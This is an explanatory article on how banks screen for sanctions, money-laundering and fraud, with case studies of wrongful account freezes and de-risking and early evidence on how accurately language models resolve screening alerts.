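# How an AI Agent Doing Compliance Screening Should Handle Ambiguous Cases and Appeals

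## How sanctions, money-laundering and fraud screening works

Banks and payment firms screen their customers and payments for signs of financial crime. Software compares names with official lists of sanctioned people, and compares movements of money with patterns that investigators associate with laundering or fraud. When it finds a possible match, it produces an alert. Someone then has to decide whether the customer is actually the person on the list, or whether the activity is actually suspicious. Human analysts used to do all of this work. AI agents, which are language models that can look things up in a bank's records and take actions in its systems, now do part of it.

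Screening is hard because nearly all the people behind the alerts are innocent, but a few are not. The Federal Reserve staff paper *Can LLMs Improve Sanctions Screening in the Financial System?* (Allen and Hatfield, 2025) describes the consequences of two kinds of error. A miss, where a real case gets through, can bring fines and enforcement action against the firm. A false positive, where an alert or restriction falls on the wrong person, takes up staff time, slows payments and harms the customer. Much of the burden of a false positive falls on the customer, who may be unable to pay rent or get their wages.

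### Three kinds of screening

Sanctions screening checks whether a customer, or the other party to a payment, is a person or company on a sanctions list. The *Wolfsberg Guidance on Sanctions Screening* (2019), written by the Wolfsberg Group of thirteen large international banks, defines it as "the comparison of one string of text against another". Firms screen their customer files when an account opens and at intervals afterwards, sometimes daily. They also screen payments, and commonly screen cross-border payments before the money moves. The customer either is the listed person or is someone else, whatever the size of the payment. Liability is strict, so a firm that moves money for a listed person may have broken the law even if it made an honest mistake. Yet OpenSanctions' *More than a Technical Problem* (2025) warns that a name may be the only clue in sanctions screening, whereas in most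 fields it is one of several.

Money-laundering monitoring looks for suspicious patterns in the way money moves, rather than checking against a list. It usually starts from rules, and the bank in *Machine Learning in Transaction Monitoring* (2022) ran its payments through 70 to 100 of them. One familiar rule looks for large sums split into smaller ones to stay under a threshold, such as the $10,000 above which American banks must report cash transactions. *Fighting Money Laundering with Statistics and Machine Learning* (2022) gives this practice, called smurfing, as an example of criminals adapting to controls. A shopkeeper who deposits $9,000 of takings every Friday looks much the same. If the firm finds the activity suspicious, it files a suspicious activity report, which is a confidential report to the authorities, and it does not have to prove whether a crime occurred. The Bank Policy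 Institute, a trade group for large American banks, stresses that such a report is not a finding of guilt.

Fraud screening looks for misuse of a payment or an account. The culprit may be a thief with a stolen password, or a caller who has talked the customer into sending savings to a stranger. It may also be the account holder, acting as a money mule by letting criminals pass stolen money through the account. The firm often has only seconds to decide, because a completed transfer is hard to get back. It learns fairly soon whether it was right, because victims of fraud complain. Laundering has no direct victim and, as *Fighting Money Laundering with Statistics and Machine Learning* points out, can stay hidden for longer than card or wire fraud.

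Sanctions, money-laundering and fraud screening overlap in practice. For example, a mule account is fraud from the victim's perspective and laundering from the bank's. But an agent that handles all three has to keep the questions separate, because evidence that settles one may be worthless for another. A customer's confirmation that they made a payment helps resolve a fraud alert but not a sanctions alert. Ten years of blameless transactions are evidence against laundering, but they do little to show that the account holder is not the person on a sanctions list.

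### From alert to outcome

A hypothetical shop owner banks with a European lender. A 4,200-euro payment to the shop raises an alert because the owner's name resembles a name on a sanctions list. The list entry gives only a year of birth, which matches the owner's.

The alert arose when the screening software compared the names, addresses, banks and free text in the payment message with the list. It used fuzzy matching, which scores how similar two strings of text are instead of requiring an exact match. Screening needs this tolerance because people misspell names and transliterate them in different ways. One common score, edit distance, counts the single-character changes needed to turn one string into another, but it is a crude guide to whether two names refer to the same entity. Allen and Hatfield's test data include Mellat Insurance Company, a name from the American lists. It takes eleven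 changes to turn this into "Mellat Ins. Co.", the same firm, but only five to turn it into "Mellot Insurance Corp.", which represents a different firm.

Somebody also has to choose the score at which an alert fires. OFAC, the US Treasury office that administers American sanctions, offers a public search tool with a slider for setting this score, but recommends no particular setting. A low setting catches more spellings of listed names but also flags more people who aren't listed, while a high one misses people who are. In *Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?*, Huyut (2026) tested a fuzzy filter with a threshold of 85 out of 100 on synthetic customers built from the British and EU lists. The filter raised an alert for every listed person whose name appeared exactly as listed. When an Arabic-origin name appeared in Turkish spelling, such as Abdurrahman for Abd al-Rahman, it caught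 69%. The other 31% never reached any reviewer, so more careful review later in the process could not have found them.

The firm holds the shop owner's 4,200 euro payment before anyone reviews the alert, because screening a payment is useful only while the firm can still stop it. A slow review therefore restricts the customer even if the firm eventually releases the payment.

Level 1 is the first quick review. The Wolfsberg Group says that an alert is not, by itself, an indication of sanctions risk, and the level 1 reviewer checks whether the other facts support the match. Under the written policy in Huyut's experiment, which is of the kind a bank might adopt, the reviewer may clear an alert (close it as not a concern) only on clear evidence that the date of birth conflicts with every date on the list entry or that the name is a different name. Variant spellings, transliterations and changes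 of word order count as the same name. A different nationality is not enough to clear an alert. The reviewer sends all other alerts to level 2.

Under that policy, a level 1 reviewer cannot clear the shop owner based on date of birth. The bank has the owner's full date of birth, but the entry gives only a year, and the years match. Unless the reviewer can show that the two names are different, rather than two spellings of the same name, the reviewer must escalate the case, which means passing it to a human (or a more senior human) for a decision.

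Level 2 is the fuller investigation. OFAC's guidance, rewritten in September 2026, describes the work well, although a European bank answers first to European law. The investigator checks which list the alert came from, then compares every detail in the entry with everything known about the customer, and may ask for a birth certificate, driving licence or company registration. If the listed person is well known, published photographs can help. A firm that can "reasonably determine the match is not valid" may go ahead with the payment. If several details agree and nothing rules the match out, the firm follows its procedure for likely matches, checks whether a licence or exemption permits the payment, and decides whether it must block the money or only refuse the transaction. It then has ten business days to report a block or refusal. Some firms add a four-eye review, in which a second person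 must approve the decision.

The rewritten guidance makes an important change for ambiguous cases. OFAC (2015) recommended that firms talk to the office before blocking a transaction if they had neither an exact match nor other information pointing to a sanctions target. The 2026 text says that OFAC does not confirm potential matches or false positives, and encourages firms to make their own risk-based decisions.

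A money-laundering alert follows a similar route, but the final decision is different. An officer reviews the activity and either dismisses the alert or reports the activity. The table shows the possible outcomes for all three kinds of screening.

| Outcome | What the firm does | What the shop owner would notice |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | Closes the alert and releases the payment. Some firms say "discount". | A short delay, perhaps nothing at all |
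| Request for information | Asks the customer or another bank for facts that could settle the matter | Questions to answer while the payment waits |
| Hold | Stops one payment or amount for a short time while staff check facts | 4,200 euros missing, with the rest of the account still usable |
| Freeze | Stops the use of all funds in the account, with no fixed end unless law or policy sets one | No way to pay rent, suppliers or staff from the account |
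| Report | Tells the authorities about a sanctions match or a suspicion of crime | Nothing from a suspicious activity report, because the law usually forbids "tipping off" the customer that one exists |
| Closure | Ends the relationship with the customer | A search for another bank |

Several of these outcomes can happen together. *Machine Learning for Tangible Effects* (2023) describes a bank workflow in which a manual investigation can lead to both account closure and a mandatory report. The outcomes also have different legal bases. Under OFAC's guidance, the duty to block property applies when there is a valid match with a sanctions target, and an unresolved resemblance does not meet that standard. Filing a suspicious activity report fulfils a duty to inform the authorities, but whether to close the account afterwards is often the firm's own choice.

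### Why most alerts are false

Suppose a bank has 1,000,000 customers, of whom 10 are on a sanctions list. Its software raises an alert on 95% of the listed customers and, by mistake, on 1% of everyone else. On average, it produces 9.5 true alerts (0.95 × 10) and about 10,000 false ones (0.01 × 999,990), so roughly one alert in 1,050 concerns a listed person.

The general formula is short. If *b* is the share of customers on the list (the base rate), *d* the detection rate and *f* the rate of false alerts among everyone else, then the chance that an alert is real is

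*db* / (*db* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

When *b* is one in 100,000, false alerts far outnumber true ones. Perfect detection would raise the share of alerts that are true to only about one in 1,000, while cutting the false-alert rate from 1% to 0.1% would raise it to about one in 106. This is why firms put so much effort into extra identifying details, which, if correct, remove false alerts without removing true ones.

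The alert raises the chance that this customer is listed about 95-fold, from one in 100,000 to one in 1,050. The shop owner's matching birth year raises it further. If the birth years of the 10,000 wrongly flagged customers were spread evenly over 50 years, about 200 of them would share the listed person's year by coincidence, alongside the 9.5 true matches, and the chance would be about one in 22. Adults bunch in the middle of the age range, so coincidences are probably more common and the true chance lower. The owner is very probably innocent, but the remaining doubt is far too large for a bank under strict liability to ignore.

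### The "90 to 95%" figure

People in the industry often say that 90 to 95% of alerts are false positives, but this widely repeated figure rests on little evidence. Furst, in *End the False Positive Alerts Plague in Anti-Money Laundering (AML) Systems*, a guest post on a software vendor's blog, takes it from a report by the accountancy firm PwC. Nahimana and Gaba (2026), in *Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money*, repeat it from another paper, and their own data are synthetic. Irwin (2026), an executive at a screening vendor, calls 95% the industry's "dirty secret benchmark" in *Under AMLA, 95% false positives become a regulator's problem* but gives no source. Other papers give higher figures. For example, *Anti-Money Laundering Alert Optimization Using Machine Learning with Graphs* (2021) gives 95 to 98%, also citing another source.

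The best counts come from the Bank Policy Institute's *Getting to Effectiveness*, a survey of nineteen American banks, each with roughly $50 billion or more in assets. In 2017 the banks reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed over 640,000 suspicious activity reports, or one report for every 25 alerts. By that ratio, about 96% of alerts led to no report. The Institute lobbies for lighter rules, but its counts are large and specific.

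EY (2018), another accountancy firm, surveyed mostly European operations and found that the share of alerts leading to reports varied widely by line of business: 14% in retail banking, 6% in corporate banking, 1% in wealth management and 0.2% in markets businesses. About three quarters of the retail alerts went no further than the first review. Napier AI, also a vendor, cites an even lower rate from a 2020 report by the US Government Accountability Office. In 2018, a community bank reviewed about 7,000 alerts, investigated 60 and filed nine reports, or about 0.1% of alerts.

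So "around 95%" is a fair summary of money-laundering alerts at large American banks in 2017, provided that "false" means "did not lead to a report". The ratio is only approximate, because several alerts can feed one report and some reports start from a colleague's tip instead of an alert. A cleared alert may also have been a real case. In the standard process that PwC (2019) describes, staff do no further work on alerts they judge not suspicious, so nobody is in a position to find out. And many reported customers are innocent. Banks that kept track told the Bank Policy Institute that law enforcement followed up a median of 4% of their reports. In the same 2020 report, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) says that law enforcement agencies had reviewed at least 60% of all reports filed. But an agency can review a report without going back to the bank with questions.

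The 95% figure also fits some systems badly. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) describes a bank whose existing rules for finding likely bad actors had a yield of 61%, which would put false alerts nearer 40%. For sanctions, 95% is much too low. Banks surveyed by the Bank Policy Institute reported true matches at a median of 0.00004%, and some had found no true customer match at all. The survey does not give the base for that percentage, but if it is everything screened, the rate is one true match in 2.5 million. None of these sources counts fraud alerts separately, and most of the hard numbers are eight or nine years old.

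### What AI agents do in 2026

Firms were automating parts of this work well before language models. EY found that 74% of its respondents had invested, or planned to invest, in software that scores alerts or closes them automatically. Automation is attractive because most investigators did first reviews (67%, compared with 22% who did detailed investigations). Deployments differ in how much the software may do before a person sees the case.

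An AI agent's most modest role is to gather evidence and write it up. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* reports a month of live use at an institution with three full-time analysts. The system looks for money mules and writes a narrative for each alert, giving the red flags, the reasons and references to the evidence. The analysts then decide. Yield rose from 61% under the old rules to 89%, though the trial was small and the increase reflects better detection as well as better write-ups. The analysts said the narratives helped them judge quickly whether an alert was plausible before committing to a full investigation. They also watched some low-priority alerts for a few weeks, because accounts like these frequently turned bad in that time.

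A system can also recommend or make a decision. Huyut lists several production studies of language models in this area, including one that adjudicates watchlist hits, but all use proprietary data that outsiders cannot check. Chartis Research's *The third era of alert adjudication*, co-written with the vendor Silent Eight, presents AI agents that adjudicate alerts as the successor to scoring systems. The report is partly a sales document and gives no error rates. Measuring how often language models get these decisions right requires controlled tests.

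There is better-documented precedent for letting an older kind of model clear alerts on its own. The bank in *Machine Learning in Transaction Monitoring* tested a set-up in which a random forest, a statistical model built from many decision trees, scored alerts from the bank's simpler rules and closed the lowest-scoring ones. Investigators never saw those alerts, but a dedicated team evaluated what the model had closed. Without that team, the bank would have had no way of noticing a miss. Such a system can miss a substantial share of suspicious cases. *Anti-Money Laundering Alert Optimization Using Machine Learning with Graphs* cut false positives by 80% on a real bank's data while keeping just over 90% of the true ones, so nearly a tenth of the suspicious cases could have been closed along with the false positives.

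An AI agent's speed limits where it can be used in screening. The large language models that Allen and Hatfield tested in 2025 were more than ten thousand times slower than fuzzy matching, and the paper proposes using them only on the uncertain cases that a fast filter passes along. In payment screening, the agent would therefore review payments after an alert, when they have already been stopped.

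Of these roles, restricting customers without human approval has the least public evidence. None of these sources describes an AI agent that freezes a customer's account on its own. Simpler software does routinely restrict people: a sanctions filter holds the shop owner's 4,200 euros automatically, and card issuers' fraud systems decline purchases in the same way. An EU regulation that applies from July 2027 will require "meaningful human intervention" when an automated system decides whether to take on, refuse or keep a customer, or how closely to check one. The decisions Huyut quotes from the regulation do not include holding a single payment.

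## What wrongful freezes and de-risking do to people

Simple software and blanket rules have wrongly restricted customers in well-documented cases. In 2020 Bank of America used an automated filter to reject theft claims from people living on unemployment benefits, and froze their cards. In 2025 Thai banks tracing stolen money suspended the accounts of shopkeepers who had only received it as payment for a sale. Someone who looked at the facts of each customer's case could have corrected these errors.

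De-risking, where a firm refuses or drops a whole group of customers, harms people even when the firm has made no mistake about them. A bank may know that a charity is honest and still close its account because it has decided that charities of that type cost too much to check. Better evidence about a customer would correct a mistake, but it would not change this kind of policy.

### The Bank of America filter

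Bank of America paid unemployment benefits for twelve American states on prepaid debit cards. If a cardholder reported that someone had stolen money from the card, federal law gave the bank ten business days to investigate, or longer if it provisionally refunded the money. The bank had to prove that the cardholder had authorised the withdrawal. Until late September 2020, its staff could check where the withdrawal took place, look at cash-machine footage and contact the cardholder.

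Claims surged that summer, and on 28 September the bank brought in an automated filter with three indicators. If a claim met any of them, the bank rejected it without further investigation and froze the cardholder's account. The cardholder could not spend the benefits already in the account, and the state could not pay in new ones. This account comes mainly from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Consent Order* (2022), which settled the American regulator's case against the bank. The bank neither admitted nor denied the findings.

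One of the indicators was crude. Judge Gonzalo Curiel's *Order Granting Class Plaintiffs’ Motion for Class Certification* (US District Court for the Southern District of California, 2025) describes it as covering withdrawals that needed a PIN. Any Californian who reported an unauthorized cash-machine withdrawal therefore triggered it. Among those claims, the detection rate and the false-alert rate were both 100%. The formula in the previous section then reduces to the base rate, so a flagged claim was exactly as likely to be fraudulent as cash-machine claims in general.

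The bank had reason to know this, because an internal presentation from September 2020 acknowledged that "fraudulent determinations would require a detailed review of specific accounts" and called such a review unmanageable given the volume.

Over 100,000 cardholders made claims that met an indicator, and the bank relied on the filter alone to reject them. Some were surely fraudsters, but the CFPB found that the bank had wrongly rejected claims from tens of thousands of Californians, and it counted about 188,000 claims nationwide from people it classed as wrongly treated. The bank also applied the filter to more than 11,000 Californian claims that it had already investigated and paid, and took the money back. One claimant, Kuang Ting Chong, had received a letter saying that a $1,000 refund was permanent. A month later the bank reversed the refund, which left the account overdrawn, and then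 used new benefit payments to cover the overdraft.

Candace Koole's case shows how the filter affected a customer. In a declaration to the US District Court for the Southern District of California, Koole described having a card repeatedly declined while trying to buy groceries on 30 December 2020. The account held $8.37, down from over $9,000 a week earlier, because a thief had withdrawn $8,760 over nine days. Koole reported the theft at once, and later that day the bank froze the account, which stayed frozen for 77 days. In a letter dated the day after the report, the bank said it had closed the claim because it suspected fraud.

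Until mid-March 2021, the notices that told Californians their claims had been rejected did not mention that the bank had also frozen their accounts. From December the bank sent a separate letter about the freeze, several days after it took effect, but some people never got one. Many found out about the freeze when a shop refused their card.

People who called the bank to ask for their money back learned that they had to prove their identity to California's Employment Development Department, the state agency that awarded the benefits. In August 2020, the agency answered and resolved 1% of its incoming calls. Bank staff had met with the agency dozens of times over the summer, but the bank did not tell the agency about the filter before turning it on. The bank let people bypass the agency only when their hardship complaints reached bank executives through a politician, a lawyer, a legal aid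 group or the media, which was little help to cardholders without such contacts.

Cardholders went weeks or months without benefits. The CFPB found that some missed phone and utility bills or ran up late fees and interest on other accounts, and some faced eviction, foreclosure or the repossession of a car. It did not count how many people had each problem. Another claimant, Azuri Moon, spent about eleven hours on the phone over four days to report the theft. Moon, who had been receiving about $600 every two weeks, was then frozen out for 91 days, or six to seven payment periods.

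On 18 March 2021 the bank stopped freezing accounts and began blocking them. A block also prevented every transaction, but the bank would lift it once the cardholder proved their identity directly to the bank. This was an improvement because it no longer sent people to an agency that could not answer the phone, but some still waited weeks. The bank converted Koole's freeze to a block on the first day but did not lift the block until 5 April, and Moon waited until 15 April. Both learned about the conversion only from documents in their lawsuit. Claims that met an indicator also continued to fail automatically until June, when the injunction in *Yick v. Bank of America* (2021) barred the bank from considering the filter's results.

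ABC7 News, a television station in the San Francisco area, reported around the time of the injunction that the bank had rejected about 150,000 claims on Californian cards. About 27,000 cardholders appealed, and about 15,000 of them got refunds, so the bank overturned more than half of the decisions that people challenged. That rate can't be applied to people who didn't appeal, because fraudsters had less reason to appeal, while some honest people would have given up or never received the letter. Still, by the bank's own review, at least 15,000 people had been telling the truth.

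In July 2022 the CFPB fined the bank $100 million. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, fined it another $125 million and ordered compensation for people who had lost access to their benefits (OCC, 2022). The bank had to refund the stolen money, pay a lump sum for the time the account was frozen or blocked, and individually review the case of anyone who could show larger losses. The CFPB estimated in *Federal Regulators Fine Bank of America $225 Million* that this redress would total hundreds of millions of dollars. Its order also forbids the bank from freezing these accounts, or rejecting these claims, solely because of an automated filter.

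In March 2026 the bank asked the court to dismiss the claims, arguing that it had fully compensated everyone in the case and that the group suing it includes criminals. American Banker's *BofA seeks to dismiss COVID-era unemployment fraud claims* quotes the bank on the "inability to distinguish between legitimate cardholders and criminal fraudsters". The bank's fraud filter had the same problem. In August Judge Curiel refused to dismiss most of the claims, and according to the Daily Journal's *Bank of America to face trial over California EDD debit card fraud* (2026), the bank must now face trial on claims by more than 100,000 Californians. No court has yet decided whether the bank acted with malice.

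### The Thai account freezes

The Thai freezes began as a sensible way to recover stolen money, which scammers move quickly through mule accounts. A 2025 royal decree requires banks to halt suspect transactions so that police can trace the money and return it. *BOT, TCSD and banks hold urgent talks Sunday* (The Nation, 2025) reports that police and banks began tracing money through more accounts in September 2025. If someone uses a mule account to buy lunch, the trace now leads from the victim to the mule and on to the food stall, whose owner had no way of knowing where the money came from.

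Small retailers complained on social media that banks had frozen their accounts with little or no warning. Thai PBS World reported that some could not access their money because of a transfer from a source they didn't recognize. Daranee Saeju, an assistant governor of the Bank of Thailand, the central bank, also blamed some banks for failing to update their end-of-day balances.

Neither of the two published counts gives the total for the whole episode or the number of innocent account holders. The Nation's *Thai Banks Pledge Urgent Action to Unblock Accounts Amid Fraudulent Transfer Crisis* (2025) reports about 10,000 suspended accounts for 7 to 11 September. Pattaya Mail's *Bank of Thailand speeds up account unfreezing* (2025) reports an average of 10,000 a week during September, but describes the accounts as flagged rather than suspended. The figures are consistent if 10,000 was the normal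 weekly number, and officials did say that the number had not risen significantly. But a day earlier, Daranee had said that the wider tracing was suspending more accounts and affecting more people.

The release figures are even harder to interpret. Officials reviewed just over 100 cases on 14 September and unblocked 11. The Nation reports officials' explanation that most of the other accounts were directly linked to the fraudulent money trail. Pattaya Mail also reports 11 releases from 100 complaints, almost certainly the same cases, but attributes the low number to "verification limitations". The first explanation would mean that there was some basis for most of the freezes, while the second would mean that the figure mainly reflects how slowly officials could check.

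Even a direct link to stolen money would not show guilt, since a food stall paid by a mule has one. A senior official at the digital ministry gave another set of figures. More than 1,300 people had asked for release, but only 300 supplied the necessary details, and officials unlocked about 10% of those. The official said the rest showed behaviour consistent with mule accounts. Such behaviour is stronger evidence than a link in a trail, but the agencies that judged it had also ordered the suspensions. These figures do not show that 90% of the 10,000 were mules.

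Within days the authorities changed the procedure, mainly by having banks hold only the disputed amount. If a shop with 50,000 baht in its account received a suspect payment of 500, the bank would hold the 500 and leave the rest usable. Officials maintained that this had always been the rule. In The Nation's *DES explains money trail suspension, not account seizure* (2025), the digital ministry says that the accounts stayed active and that only a formal police seizure order could freeze a whole balance. That is hard to reconcile with what the retailers described, or with the banks' promise a day later to adjust their processes. Either some banks had been holding more money than the decree required, or the held amounts were most of what small traders had.

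The authorities also set deadlines for release. Banks promised to unfreeze innocent customers' accounts within four hours of being contacted, or one working day at most, down from three to seven days. The police gave themselves twelve hours, according to Pattaya Mail's *Royal Thai Police order 12-hour review to unfreeze wrongly blocked bank accounts*. A suspension would lapse after seven days unless the police found new evidence to justify a seizure. Customers would receive a text or app message with instructions on the night of the suspension, and the central bank was working on releasing innocent customers' accounts before anyone complained. The reports give no figures on how often the banks or the police kept these promises.

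The freezes also affected people whose own accounts were not frozen. In Thairath's *Bank of Thailand Explains Unusual Cash Withdrawals in September 2025* (2026), the central bank attributes that month's abnormal withdrawals to fear of the freezes. People took out cash to hold and spend, and more merchants asked for it. Payments were back to normal by October, but a count of frozen accounts would leave out this disruption.

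### False matches with a terrorist list

Thai shopkeepers became suspects because of who had paid them, but a person's name can also be enough to raise suspicion. In 2011 Sergio Ramirez tried to buy a car in California, and the dealer ran a credit check. TransUnion, one of the three big American credit bureaus, supplied the report, which carried an alert that his name matched one on the OFAC sanctions list. The salesman refused to sell to him, and Ramirez's wife bought the car instead. TransUnion's product had compared only first and last names. When Ramirez asked for his file, the company sent him a copy without the alert, followed by a separate letter about it.

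Ramirez sued on behalf of 8,185 people with similar alerts. In *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021), the US Supreme Court ruled five to four that most of them could not claim damages in federal court. The majority accepted that 1,853 people had suffered a concrete harm because TransUnion had sent their alerts to businesses during the seven months at issue. The other 6,332 had the same false alert in their files, but no business had seen it during that period. The majority compared this to a defamatory letter left in a desk drawer. Justice Clarence Thomas, in dissent, argued that breaching a duty owed to each of these people was enough of an injury.

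The ruling is about who may sue and does not measure harm, but the case shows that the number of false matches can differ greatly from the number of people they hurt. About 23% of the alerts in the case reached a business within seven months. The proportion of false matches that hurt someone is likely to be higher in payment screening, where the alert itself holds up the money.

### When a bank drops a whole group

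Britain has the best official figures on customers whom banks turn away or drop because of financial crime. Every year firms tell the regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), how many customer relationships they ended mainly for that reason. The FCA's *Information on annual financial crime data return* (2026) reports 453,230 for 2024/25, compared with 45,091 in 2016/17.

Laleye (2026), in *Major banking rule change coming next month*, calls this a tenfold increase in closed accounts. That claim has two weaknesses. The FCA says it does not routinely count closed accounts, and a customer relationship may involve several accounts. It also warns that the 2016/17 figures may be inaccurate, because the return was new and firms filled it in as best they could. The rise is about sixfold measured from 2017/18 and 2.4-fold from 2018/19. The number has clearly grown, but nobody can say how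 much of the early growth came from better reporting.

A separate release from the FCA covers a slightly different group of firms, banks and building societies, and adds several other measures.

| Financial year | Relationships ended | Relationships refused | Suspicion reports sent to the authorities | New restraint orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019/20 | 256,176 | 385,602 | 469,190 | 2,497 |
| 2020/21 | 350,705 | 614,864 | 504,373 | 2,785 |
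| 2021/22 | 363,555 | 703,107 | 651,681 | 3,041 |
| 2022/23 | 325,653 | 897,219 | 589,983 | 3,287 |
| 2023/24 | 421,116 | 1,063,853 | 616,948 | 3,699 |
| 2024/25 | 473,556 | 1,076,895 | 620,872 | 4,350 |

Over five years, banks nearly tripled their refusals and increased closures by 85%, while their suspicion reports rose by 32%. In 2024/25 they ended about 109 customer relationships for every new restraint order, a court order that stops a suspect from dealing with their assets.

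That ratio does not show how many closures were justified. Prosecutors seek restraint orders in only a small fraction of cases, and a bank may have good grounds to drop a fraudster whom the police never pursue. Each firm also decides for itself whether crime was the main reason for a closure. The FCA checks the quality of the data, and customers can take a closure to the Financial Ombudsman Service, but the figures do not include the outcomes of those complaints. The refusals may also count one person several times, since someone turned away by five banks could appear in five returns.

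The FCA has examined account closures more closely twice, first after a row over a private bank's closure of the politician Nigel Farage's account. For that review, *UK Payment Accounts* (2023), it asked 34 firms how many accounts they had declined, suspended or closed in the year to June 2023, and why. Among the middle half of firms, closures ran from 0.2% to 3.4% of personal accounts and from 1% to 6.9% of business accounts. Suspensions ran from 0.1% to 2.3% of personal accounts. The FCA gave ranges because the data were too inconsistent to average. These rates cover every reason for closure, the most common being dormancy and concerns about financial crime.

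Refusal rates for basic accounts, which the largest lenders must offer to people who cannot get another account, had ranged from 1% to 35.7%. The FCA's *UK Payment Accounts Access and Closures* (2024) found that most of this gap came from how firms recorded applications rather than how strict they were. Some firms ran their crime checks before the customer reached the basic-account form, so they recorded those refusals elsewhere.

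For this second review, the FCA read samples of case files and firms' policies, and met charities, consumer groups and trade bodies. It found no evidence that banks were closing accounts over political views. It did find a category of "non-specific financial crime concerns", in which the firm worried more about a type of customer, or the cost of checking that type, than about anything the individual had done. Pawnbrokers, defence companies and adult entertainment businesses often faced extra scrutiny or refusal. Some adult performers had to use personal accounts, which showed clients their real names and exposed them to blackmail. The FCA also heard reports of banks closing the accounts of performers' relatives.

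Bank procedures also caused problems for customers when there was no evidence of crime. Several charities told the FCA that a bank required all of an account's signatories to visit a branch together before it would change one of them. Application forms had no place for roles such as treasurer. The banks had some reason to find charities difficult, since each new name means more work and one charity had more than 100 trustees. Some people with learning disabilities could not open an account because staff assumed they needed someone with power of attorney.

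Representatives of Muslim communities said that banks were more likely to reject applicants with "Muslim-sounding" names. The FCA reported the concern but did not measure the effect. Such an effect is plausible because name matching produces more false alerts for people whose names are common on sanctions lists or have several English spellings. The size of the effect in Britain is unknown. Many firms could not even tell the FCA how many customers from a given business sector they had refused. Staff had filed large numbers of cases under "other", and several firms changed their stated reasons after rereading the files.

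The evidence on migrants and the firms that send their money home is thinner and older. In 2013 Barclays moved to close the account of Dahabshiil, a remittance company that many Somali families relied on, and the High Court in London temporarily blocked the closure. A World Bank survey for the G20 in 2015 found that 28% of the money-transfer operators that replied could no longer get banking services. The survey was voluntary, and firms in trouble had more reason to answer, so the figure is a poor guide to the whole industry. Immigration law also requires British banks to refuse or close migrants' accounts in certain circumstances. The FCA could not draw detailed conclusions from its figures about which customer groups account closures affected.

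An appeal does little for someone harmed by a policy like this. Except for basic accounts, British firms may refuse or drop customers because they are unprofitable, so there may be no mistake for a reviewer to find. A rule that took effect in April 2026 gives holders of new accounts 90 days' notice of closure, but banks can skip the notice if they suspect crime.

### The case for strict screening

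Fraud does great damage, much of it to ordinary people. Mortgage Solutions' *Farage-inspired de-banking review reveals zero accounts closed solely due to political beliefs* (2023) repeats figures that the FCA published alongside its findings on account closures. England and Wales had 3.7 million incidents of fraud in 2022, or 40% of all crime. Victims lost £485.2 million that year to scams in which they sent the money themselves, and members of Cifas, a British fraud-prevention body, prevented more than £1.3 billion of further losses. In Thailand, people were reporting over 1,000 new fraud cases a day when the freezes began.

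Laundering is harder to measure. The best-known estimate, from the UN Office on Drugs and Crime, is that criminals laundered about $1.6 trillion in 2009, or 2.7% of world output. That estimate is old and very rough, and it counts the proceeds of drugs, theft and trafficking rather than losses. The victims of those crimes never appear in a bank's statistics.

Bank of America also faced a real emergency. California's auditor had put fraudulent benefit claims at nearly $10.4 billion by January 2021, and the CFPB accepted that a significant number of criminals were drawing benefits and then filing false theft reports to be paid again. If the bank refunded claims provisionally while it investigated, as the law required when an investigation ran late, a criminal could withdraw the refund and disappear. This gave the bank a reason to act fast, and Thai police had a similar one.

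These facts strongly support stopping suspect money quickly, but they give much weaker support to a filter that flags every cash-machine claim, because it reduces fraudulent refunds only by refusing honest people too. The CFPB found that no benefit to consumers or competition outweighed the injury to Californian cardholders. Other measures might have reduced both kinds of error. Bank of America began putting security chips in its ordinary debit cards in 2014, but until July 2021 the unemployment cards had only a magnetic stripe, which is easier to copy. The two sides' experts disagree about why the chips were delayed.

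Preventing crime can even be a reason against de-risking. A bank that closes a suspicious account protects itself, but the customer still needs to move money. The FCA warned that people who lose their accounts may turn to informal services that no regulator oversees, where nobody screens the payments.

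## How accurately language models resolve alerts

Language models are much better than older screening software at telling whether two names belong to the same person or company. They are less reliable at simple checks that ordinary code always gets right, such as whether two dates of birth conflict. In the most informative public test on sanctions alerts, three models sent fewer innocent customers to level 2 than a fixed rule did, but each cleared about 2% of the listed people whose alerts it reviewed. On money-laundering alerts, which concern behaviour rather than identity, a language model working alone did worse than ordinary statistical models.

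Banks rarely share their alerts, so most of this evidence comes from synthetic customers or from pairs of records outside any live case.

### How string matching scores two names

String-matching software usually scores the similarity of two names from 0 to 100. With edit distance, it counts the single-character changes needed to turn one name into the other, divides by the length of the longer name, subtracts the result from one, and multiplies by 100. Compared with "Mellat Insurance Company" from the earlier example, "Mellat Ins. Co.", the same firm, scores 54, while "Mellot Insurance Corp.", a different firm, scores 79.

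Other methods compare names differently. Jaro-Winkler counts matching characters and gives extra weight to the start of the name. Token sort puts the words of each name in alphabetical order before comparing them, so swapping a first name and a surname doesn't change the score. Token set bases most of the score on the words both names share.

Firms also tidy the text before comparing it, for example by removing punctuation and writing out abbreviations. After that, "Mellat Ins. Co." is identical to the listed name and scores 100. But "Mellot" is still one letter away from "Mellat", and the spelling alone doesn't show whether that is a typing error or another company.

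The same problem affects personal names. *Structure-Guided Entity Resolution* (Chourasia, Kapoor and Patil, 2026) gives Subham and Shubham as two spellings of one Indian name, and Vipin and Bipin as two different names. Both pairs have an edit distance of one. Someone who knows Indian names can tell which pair is a single name, but string matching compares only the letters.

### Telling two names apart

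Allen and Hatfield tested whether language models have enough of this knowledge to do better. They took 260 organisation names and 429 street addresses from the American lists and paired each with four other strings: an exact copy, an unrelated entry, a plausible respelling, and a similar string that referred to a different organisation or address. They then asked a larger and a smaller model from each of four developers to score all 2,756 pairs from 0 to 100.

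The larger models produced 92% fewer false positives than the best string method and found 11% more of the true matches. The smaller models found just as many matches and cut false positives by 80%.

Those comparisons used string matching at its best, with tidied text and software that chose among several scoring methods. On the raw text, the models led by 40% in finding true matches. Writing out abbreviations cut that lead to about 17%, so much of the models' apparent skill came from handling abbreviations such as "Ltd" for "Limited". Their lead on false positives hardly changed, as the Mellat example would suggest, because tidying the text helps to recognise the same firm but does little to rule out a different one.

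These results don't establish whether the models would do as well on a bank's own mix of near-misses. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the near-matches in the test data, and the researchers checked them. The names came from ten countries whose main languages use the Roman alphabet, whereas the most common original languages on the American lists are Russian, Arabic, Chinese and Farsi. None were personal names. Half of the pairs were true matches, compared with about one alert in 1,050 in the earlier example of a bank with a million customers.

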